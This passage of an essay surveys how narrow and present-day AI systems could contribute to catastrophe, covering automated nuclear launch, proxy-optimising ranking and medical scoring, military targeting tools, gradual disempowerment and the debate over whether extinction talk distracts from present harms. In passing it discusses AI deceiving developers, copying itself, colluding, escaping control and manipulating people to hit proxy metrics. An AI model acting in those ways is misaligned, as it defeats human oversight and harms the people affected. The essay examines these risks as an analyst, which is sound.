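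A state that put an AI system in Petrov's place would face an acute version of the data problem. There are no recordings of real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train the system on simulations, and it might be least reliable in exactly the situation they built it for. In accidents like this one, a system is dangerous because people trust it with a job it does badly, not because it has learned a skill well, as the argument from narrow capability assumes. For such accidents, the argument requires only a destructive system and misplaced trust, so the premise about learning from data is unnecessary.

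Automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons is the most convincing route from a narrow system to a very large catastrophe, because the weapons already exist and nobody has to carry out difficult laboratory work. It is also one of the easier routes to block, because governments can keep people in charge of launch decisions without settling how intelligent AI will become.

### Narrow AI as the safer path

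Some researchers who fear catastrophe regard narrowness as protection. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that people can lose control of an AI only if it has enough intelligence, goals of its own, and enough freedom to act in the world. Removing any one of these should prevent most kinds of loss of control.

Training a system for one job on a limited dataset restricts its intelligence. A system trained only on driving data doesn't learn how to deceive its developers or copy itself to another computer. Engineers can also restrict its actions to controlling a car. Bengio and colleagues conclude that such narrow agents "might be operated safely", but add that several of them could still collude.

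Their main proposal is instead a "Scientist AI" with broad knowledge but no goals, which would estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true and would take no actions in the world. Because its knowledge would be broad, its safety would have to come from its lack of goals. They acknowledge that somebody could misuse it to design biological weapons, so they propose having another copy of the system estimate how much harm a reply might do, and withholding the reply if the risk is too high. They also say that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties.

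Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that acts against its developers' wishes, whereas MegaSyn was dangerous because it did what its users asked, so there is less conflict here than there seems to be. A protein-design model won't try to escape, but it will work equally well for a terrorist and a doctor. The choice between a narrow system and a general agent therefore depends on which danger one is trying to avoid.

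Narrowness can even remove a safeguard against misuse. A developer can train a language model to recognise and refuse a request for help with a weapon. MegaSyn searched for molecules with high scores and could not recognise a weapon, so any refusal would have had to come from a person or separate software. Narrow tools used to require a trained operator, which kept most people from using them, but Anthropic's protein experiment suggests that this protection is weakening.

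### Catastrophe and extinction

It is much harder to see how a narrow system could cause human extinction. An attack or accident that killed several million people would be catastrophic by Chin's definition, but would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. The survivors would isolate the sick, disconnect the failed machines, look for treatments and hunt for whoever was responsible.

To kill everyone, something would have to keep overcoming those responses. A narrow system is badly suited to that, as it is to extortion, because it can't reason about opponents who keep changing what they do. A human attacker could adapt, but he would need to stay alive and free while the societies around him collapsed. A superintelligent AI with aims of its own might manage it, which is why people in the catastrophe-centred tradition have worried more about superintelligence than about drug-design software.

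Turchin and Denkenberger suggest some ways around the difficulty. Attackers might release many different pathogens at once, so that no single response would be enough, but they would then have to solve the problems of production and delivery for each one. Or a computer attack might disable power, transport and food production together, after people had forgotten how to run them by hand. That could end modern civilisation. Whether it would also end humanity depends on whether the survivors could rebuild, and Turchin and Denkenberger give no estimate of that.

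A nuclear war started by a false alarm could kill more people than any of these attacks seems likely to, but Ord's figures imply that humanity would eventually recover from nearly all such wars. So people who care only about existential risk can reasonably give narrow systems a small share of their attention. They would have to give these systems more if they also wanted to prevent disasters that kill millions, because the systems that might contribute to such disasters already exist.

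## Systems that rank, score and target people, and how their harms could add up

A designed pathogen or a false missile warning could do enormous damage very quickly, but most narrow systems affect people through millions of small decisions, such as which posts to put at the top of a page, which patients to offer extra care and which vehicles to point out to a drone operator. None of these decisions could end civilisation on its own, but some researchers think their effects could build up into something much worse. If they are right, even someone who cares only about existential risk has a reason to work on these systems.

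### Training on whatever is in the records

Companies have records of clicks, comments and bills, but nobody has a record of whether a post was good for the person who read it or how much care a patient needed. A developer therefore picks a proxy, something in the available records that tends to correlate with the real goal, and trains a model to predict it. The system then prioritises whatever scores highest on the proxy, even where the proxy is a poor guide to the goal.

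In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives pairs of goals that are easy to confuse. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and persuading people is easier to measure than helping them work out what is true. Trial and error works for anything people can measure quickly, so Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure.

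Facebook's ranking of posts shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. In 2017 Facebook began counting an emoji reaction as worth five likes, according to documents the Washington Post described in 2021. Suppose 1,000 people see a post about a school play and 100 of them like it, while another 1,000 see a rumour about a minority, which gets 20 likes and 30 angry faces. The play scores 100 and the rumour scores 20 + 5 × 30 = 170, so Facebook shows the rumour to more people, even though half as many responded to it and most of them were angry. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

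The trouble comes from the choice of proxy, not from learning from behaviour itself. Search engines also learn from clicks, but their developers can treat it as a success when a user finds a link quickly and doesn't come back.

A bad proxy can do more harm when many organisations use it, because its mistakes can fall on the same people repeatedly. Suppose an applicant tries ten employers, each with a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is about one in 10 million. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20%. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but the shared model concentrates them on fewer people. One advantage of a shared model is that correcting it once corrects it everywhere.

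### Facebook and the violence against the Rohingya

On 25 August 2017, after an armed Rohingya group attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

Facebook was more or less the internet for most people in Myanmar who were online. For years, users called the Rohingya animals or invaders and posted calls to kill them. Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for the company could speak Burmese. The New York Times found that members of the military had secretly run pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya. In November 2018 Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using it to incite violence.

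This evidence shows that people used Facebook to spread hatred and that the company failed to stop them, but not how much the *ranking system* added, which is what matters for a claim about AI. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified the hatred. One of its most specific pieces of evidence is an internal Facebook document about a video of a leading anti-Rohingya figure. Over 70% of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who were watching something else. This is good evidence that automatic recommendation could spread such material widely, but the document dates from 2020, three years after the expulsions.

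The army had also done this before. More than 200,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, and violence in 2012 displaced around 140,000 people, mostly Rohingya, when very few people in the country were online. So mass violence against the Rohingya could happen without Facebook. But the expulsion of 2017 was much larger than the earlier ones, and years of propaganda on the country's main source of news probably made some difference. The UN mission called for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. Ranking probably contributed, but nobody knows how much, and soldiers acting on orders did most of the killing.

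Ten thousand deaths are mass deaths in the ordinary sense, but they fall far short of the several million in Chin's definition of a catastrophic risk. There is also the question of how many of those deaths to attribute to AI. If ranking was responsible for a tenth of them, a figure chosen only for illustration, AI's share was 1,000 deaths. Someone could reasonably call the event a catastrophe and still deny that it was an AI catastrophe.

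### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

The medical model that underestimated how ill Black patients were is a much clearer case, because outside researchers obtained both its scores and the patients' records. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2019 as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The hospital they studied used the scores to choose patients for a programme offering extra help with complicated illnesses. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others with fairly high scores.

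Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The bias arose because about $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. If equally ill patients had received equal scores, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

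When the researchers told the manufacturer, it confirmed the problem in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they retrained the model to predict a mixture of health and cost, keeping the rest of the method the same, and this reduced the bias by 84%.

People dispute how much Facebook contributed to harm, but nobody disputes that this system produced the scores. Its effect on people's health is much less certain. The study didn't measure how many patients became sicker or died because they missed the programme, and some who missed the automatic cut-off may have got in through their doctors.

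On the evidence available, this isn't a catastrophe by any definition that requires mass deaths. But the industry estimated that tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million Americans a year. If they caused one additional death a year for every 100,000 of those people, the total would be 2,000 deaths a year and 20,000 over a decade, twice the UN's estimate for Myanmar. These deaths would be easy to overlook because there would be no single event for journalists to report. Whether they counted as a catastrophe would depend on whether the definition requires a single event, which definitions of catastrophic risk rarely specify.

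### Systems that recommend targets

The American military's Project Maven began by training computer-vision models to recognise objects in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how the project later grew into a single program that combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text. Maven's models reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, but their use in particular strikes remains mostly secret.

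One strike became public in 2026 through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In October 2019, while American special forces were raiding the Islamic State leader's compound in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, Barakat, he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Even a detector that correctly finds a vehicle can't determine whether the people inside are fighters.

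In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a version of the same investigation, Shabibi (2026) also looks for a pattern in Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, which come from the monitoring group Airwars.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
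| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The number of deaths more than tripled, but mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there and could explain the rise in deaths per strike. Shabibi admits that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample of cases is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The data don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, but they don't show that it made them more dangerous either. The number of strikes also partly depends on the technology, since a tool that finds targets faster makes it possible to attack more of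 them.

The Israeli system Lavender is closer to the scoring of patients, because it rated individual people. In 2024 +972 Magazine, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The officers said it was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would be up to about 3,700 people, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the tool as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

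The largest known use of such systems was in the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System identified priority targets and helped to choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. On the first day of the campaign, two missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

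Accounts of the cause have changed over the year. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited reports that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible and blamed outdated targeting data. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the error. Public information and satellite pictures showed a school, but reviewers working from old information had little reason to question the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that the note was lost between systems that did not share data.

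In September, Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review that was still unreleased, although members of Congress had demanded the findings in July. According to Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the review lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts, so the headline overstates AI's role.

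These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Failing to update a database is a human mistake that could have led to the same strike in a war without AI. But Semafor also describes Maven as condensing hours or days of planning into minutes. With more time, somebody might have looked at a recent photograph, though nobody outside the investigation can say whether anyone would have.

Maven is also no longer a clear example of a narrow system. The models it used to pick out vehicles in 2019 were narrow, but in 2026 the program combines such tools with a language model, as biologists now do. The Decoder reports that it contained Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

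None of these strikes comes close to Chin's threshold. A whole war might, but we would then need to know whether AI caused the war or made it deadlier, and there is very little evidence on either.

### From many small harms to one large one

The three cases include grave harms but at most one catastrophe, and AI's contribution to that one is unknown. The argument that such systems could still threaten humanity's survival depends on how their harms interact. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, leads to extinction or permanent decline. The accumulative route is gradual, with smaller disruptions weakening society over the years until it can no longer survive a shock it would once have withstood.

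She borrows the reasoning from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to connected parts, grows as they react to it, and may eventually push the whole system past a point of no return. For example, one model's mistake may enter the data used to train other models, whose mistakes may then feed back into the first model.

Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made sensible public debate almost impossible, and criminals have turned badly secured household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure. Surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets collapse, people who no longer trust the news or their governments refuse to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger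 wars.

The collapse in this scenario starts with a blackout across three continents, which would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. The earlier harms leave people unable to recover from it, and this claim is the part of the hypothesis that most needs evidence. The scenario also relies on capable AI agents throughout the economy, so it is only partly about narrow systems, though Kasirzadeh thinks her argument also holds for extreme but narrow abilities.

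She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed many times without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a local failure can become a global one, as Covid-19 did. But connections also help people respond to a crisis. Within a year of the pandemic starting, scientists had developed several vaccines and companies were shipping them around the world. Her reply explains why a collapse might spread further than it used to, but not why it would be permanent.

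A related argument is about the collapse of a civilisation, which is much less severe than extinction. Historians since Ibn Khaldun in the fourteenth century have connected the fall of empires with a loss of social cohesion, the willingness of people to make sacrifices for one another. If social media feeds that reward outrage reduce cohesion, they might bring on civil war or economic breakdown, and a country in that state would struggle to deal with a pandemic or a dangerous AI. The last step is plausible, but the earlier ones are weak. Empires fell for many reasons long before social media existed, and historians judge how cohesive an empire was partly from knowing whether it fell.

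### Risk factors

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make a more modest claim, which doesn't depend on AI's harms causing society to collapse. They use Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which would probably not end humanity but would make the use of nuclear or biological weapons more likely.

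They trace several paths from existing AI to known dangers:

- Competition over AI raises tension between states, which makes nuclear war more likely and discourages caution in developing more powerful AI.
- Recommender systems spread false claims about vaccines, so that fewer people cooperate in a pandemic.
- Polarised voters elect politicians who can't agree on laws against any large danger.
- Surveillance makes it easier for a repressive government to stay in power indefinitely.

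They tentatively judge that relations between states matter most, because these affect five of the six sources of risk on their diagram. They base this on counting connections, and warn that any such conclusion is "speculative at best" without estimates of how strong each connection is.

The arithmetic of a risk factor is simple. If the chance of a great-power war is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is

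1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1%, that AI raises it to 1.2%, and that one great-power war in 50 would lead to an existential catastrophe. The last column counts only the first such war.

| Yearly chance of war | Chance of war within 50 years | Chance of existential catastrophe from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 0.79% |
| 1.01% | 39.8% | 0.80% |
| 1.2% | 45.3% | 0.91% |

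Raising the annual probability of war by a fifth of a percentage point adds nearly six points to the probability over 50 years. If the war killed 100 million people, that would mean almost 6 million more expected deaths. The increase would also add 0.12 points to existential risk, which is more than a thousand times the one-in-a-million reduction that a funder might hope to buy with $100 million of research.

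The result therefore depends on the 1.2% figure, and nobody knows whether it is even roughly right. If AI raises the yearly chance only to 1.01%, as in the middle row, the effect nearly disappears. Great-power wars are too rare for the historical record to settle the question. Even if the old rate were known exactly, a statistician would need roughly 10,000 years of records to tell 1% from 1.2% with any confidence.

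The example also shows that "existential risk" may not be the most useful label. A war that killed 100 million people would be a catastrophe even if humanity survived, and calling AI a risk factor for catastrophe requires fewer assumptions than calling it a risk factor for extinction.

### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed account of slow existential catastrophe concerns what happens when society stops needing people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well. They attribute this partly to people voting, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but think a larger reason may be that these systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies supply coffee because people have money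 to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.

If AI does the work more cheaply, this dependence weakens. A company that has people check every decision loses business to one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without any AI plotting against people. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but lose their say in what happens, and in the worse one they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

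Christiano had described something similar in 2019, in terms of proxies, or measures that stand in for what people want. In his scenario, companies pursue profit and increasingly get it by manipulating customers, while police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice and choose better measures, but eventually the systems become too complicated for human reasoning to correct. He thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Chin concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen after developers release a system, in deciding how society adopts AI and how people without jobs meet their needs.

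The argument is serious, but it gives little support to worries about *narrow* systems. Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with earlier machines that automated single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to do something else. Their mechanism requires AI that can replace people in nearly all cognitive work, which is close to AGI. Hiring tools and recommender systems could not do that, however many were in use. These tools do offer small-scale examples of organisations handing decisions to a system that optimises a proxy, and of how hard it can be for the people affected to object.

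Whether the milder outcome would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on one's values. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's standard of living falls. Someone who cares mainly about health, comfort and freedom from want might see it as a survivable problem of government.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas real societies also push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Displaced workers today are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Countries also differ,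 so he doubts that a process that ran to completion in the United States would do the same in the European Union or China.

This is a fair criticism of the scenarios, though a little overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route allows for local recoveries, and she argues that the capacity for self-correction diminishes, which presupposes that it exists. Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger answer. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolutions have often succeeded because soldiers refused to fire. If AI replaces workers and soldiers, these forms of resistance may stop working when people most need them. The Luddites' example isn't very encouraging either, because they failed to keep the looms out of use.

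Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause violent conflict between those who depend on it and those who have lost out, perhaps before the technology arrives. In that case, resistance might prevent gradual disempowerment but cause a different disaster.

Another objection is that almost any social problem could become "existential" under this reasoning. Poor schools make voters easier to mislead, misled voters elect worse governments, and worse governments handle pandemics badly, so poor schools are an existential risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen come close to this when they link training language models to climate catastrophe. They cite an estimate that training one model released 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world emits more than 35 billion tonnes a year, so that model accounted for less than a hundred-millionth of the annual total. AI's emissions have grown much larger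 since, but the example shows that a real connection can be too small to matter.

Anyone who calls a harm an existential risk factor should say roughly how much it changes the probability of existential catastrophe, as well as how it could contribute, and be willing to drop the label if the effect is close to nothing. Kasirzadeh herself says that not every social risk has existential implications. A harm without them can still deserve attention, as the Black patients who missed out on care did, whether or not their treatment affected humanity's survival. The inclusive view therefore doesn't need to call such harms existential risk factors. People who relabel present harms to attract money meant for existential risk may end up accepting that harms count only if they affect that risk.

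### What evidence would count

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the accumulative hypothesis is complex, and proposes computer simulations and monitoring for early warning signs. Simulations can show that a collapse is possible under certain assumptions, but not that it is likely, because the people who build them choose the assumptions. Testing each link in a causal chain separately is more promising.

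Researchers have already tested the link between ranking and polarisation. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues moved thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. After three months, these users had spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed. In a later experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents further down people's feeds on X. Within about ten days, users' feelings towards the other party had warmed by roughly two points on a 100-point scale.

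Together these results suggest that ranking has a small effect on hostility over short periods. They are evidence against the view that feeds alone are tearing societies apart. But both studies changed the feeds of a few people while everyone around them kept the same feeds, and both took place in a rich country with a free press. They are much weaker evidence about Myanmar in 2017, where one platform dominated the news and the army was using it.

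Another testable link is that false claims can make pandemics worse. In a 2021 experiment in Britain and the United States, Loomba and colleagues found that seeing misinformation about Covid vaccines lowered by about six percentage points the share of people who said they would definitely accept one. This supports one of the paths in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, although the experiment measured intentions. Because the researchers chose what people saw, it also doesn't show how much misinformation people see only because automatic systems recommend it.

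Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of the gradual disempowerment argument. Their governments rely less on taxing citizens, and many are autocracies, as we would expect if Kulveit and colleagues are right. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government relies less on taxing its citizens, though Norway still needs its people to work. A better test would be possible if labour's share of income fell well below its long-standing level of about 60%. If governments in the countries where it fell furthest kept responding to ordinary voters, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

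The most direct evidence on whether harms accumulate would be how long societies take to correct a harmful system after the first credible warning. The medical model's manufacturer was working on a better version before the study was published. In Myanmar, local groups warned Facebook for several years before the company took serious action in 2018, and by then most of the Rohingya had fled. If such delays grow longer as organisations hand more decisions to AI, and failures in one area start to slow repairs in others, Kasirzadeh's hypothesis will look much stronger than it does now.

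## Whether attention to extinction draws attention from present harms

Many critics of the catastrophe-centred view think that talk of extinction uses up the attention needed to raise money for correcting biased medical models and to win votes for laws against careless targeting. If they are right, warnings about extinction do some harm even if the danger is real, which is a reason against organising AI safety around extinction.

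The complaint could mean that talk of extinction displaces present harms from public concern, the news, budgets or legislators' schedules. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

| What extinction might displace | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction |
| Media coverage | Journalists write fewer stories about present harms when they write more about extinction |
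| Money | Funders who would have paid for work on present harms pay for work on extinction instead |
| Legislators' time | Lawmakers drop or delay bills on present harms in order to deal with extinction |

Present harms can receive a smaller share of attention without receiving less attention. If a newspaper runs 100 articles a year on present harms from AI and then adds 50 on extinction, the share on present harms falls from 100% to 67%, but the number stays the same. The critics' case is stronger where the total is fixed, as with a research grant or a day of parliamentary debate.

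### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. One premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The other is that anything with these effects distracts people from the harm AI is doing now.

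Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. They add that more investment could also support work on present problems. That is possible, but investors in AI companies mostly pay for building models, not for checking how those models affect people.

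They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that tobacco and energy executives were too, and usually played risks *down*. They attribute the executives' influence to their existing power and wealth, and think that warnings about extinction strengthen the case for regulating companies.

They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future, and cite Google's withdrawal of its image generator as a sign that companies care about present harms too. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which a company that wanted people to talk about such risks would have little reason to do. For politicians, their evidence is the California governor's veto of the bill on catastrophic risk.

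One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That is a reason to check the replies, though it doesn't make them wrong. Some have weak support. One episode at Google is little evidence of how AI companies behave in general. The replies mostly show that nobody has demonstrated a distraction, not that there isn't one. Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument also asserts all four effects, whereas a critic needs only one that diverts attention. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. Cleaning bias out of training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

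### What people worry about after reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity, another only about AI's immediate harms, and a third only about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

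Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be, though the questions varied by experiment. If attention to extinction distracts from immediate harms, people who had just read about extinction should have rated those harms lower. The table shows how much reading about extinction changed those ratings.

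| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (scale of 1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are in the opposite direction to what the distraction argument predicts. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, so the evidence against distraction is a little weaker than the paper's title suggests. But the larger experiment in June didn't reproduce that fall.

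Reading headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on the five-point scale. Participants in June still considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones.

This result is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but it is weaker evidence about months of heavy coverage. To learn what happens when a newspaper prints a story about extinction instead of one about biased software, one would need to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms, not with the control group.

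The experiments also can't show what happens to budgets or laws. Participants could give everything a high rating, whereas a funder with a fixed budget has to turn somebody down. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to conclude only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

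### What moves people to act

People can worry about something without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages about AI might get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

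Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the weakest or second-weakest theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Weapons of mass destruction did better than extinction, so the size of a harm doesn't seem to be what puts people off. Trippenbach and colleagues think people struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. In the polls they cite, about as many people worry about losing control of AI (around 60%) as about its effect on jobs (57%). Yet worry about losing control doesn't move people in the way that worry about jobs does.

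These results make it hard to believe that extinction was distracting people from other harms in 2025. But respondents only chose between messages and didn't have to act on them. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower a theme's average, as happened with mental health. And the test took place almost a year before extinction became a major news story.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, say that warnings about extinction moved them to act. They propose using concerns about jobs and children to build public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. Under this plan, attention to present harms would help to prevent extinction. But parents worried about chatbots will probably demand age limits, which would do nothing to control a superintelligence.

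### What AI researchers worry about

Critics also complain that the public debate misrepresents AI researchers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% (about 126) named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

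The figure of about 3% for existential risk leaves out related worries that the team counted separately: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, more than malicious use. The true share is probably lower, because one answer could fall into several categories and some of these answers were vague. On the other hand, a researcher who wrote "malicious use" may have been thinking of an engineered pandemic. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

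Naming a main worry is also different from estimating a probability. Someone could put existential risk at 5% or 10%, like the median researcher in the survey Jones cites, and still name misinformation as her main worry because she sees it every day.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make anyone good at predicting its effects. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part in an earlier survey of this kind. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he calls vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" for more urgent issues. Katja Grace, who led that survey, replies that there should be at least one survey of whether researchers take the risk seriously.

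Fewer than 8% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues contacted responded, and most respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The answers are also more than two years old. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of other researchers. The overall share naming either may well have grown if recent progress has persuaded more researchers that AGI is coming.

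### What journalists write about

News about AI was not mostly about extinction until late 2024, so the survey supports the critics less strongly than it would if it had been. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It used the language model GPT-4o to identify 47,731 negative effects mentioned in them. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-related and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones.

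The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looks more closely at news coverage in six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common in that coverage, although right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse.

Both samples exclude paywalled articles. Counting mentions also gives a front-page warning the same weight as a passing remark, so extinction may have been more prominent than its rank suggests. Testing for displacement would require counting stories about present harms each month and checking whether they became rarer whenever extinction was in the news. The obvious months to examine are May 2023 and September 2026, but both samples end before September 2026.

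### Money

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, makes the most developed complaint about resources. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the sole focus. It prefers to work on current and near-term harms, and to build institutions that could also cope with later ones.

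Müller and Spielkamp accept that research on present and future risks could, in theory, inform each other. They think this no longer holds once longtermists count future generations, because no present injustice can then matter as much as extinction. They call such calculations falsely precise, since probabilities of unprecedented events come from polling experts and not from observed frequencies. They also argue that this reasoning gives little weight to rights and dignity, which are hard to quantify.

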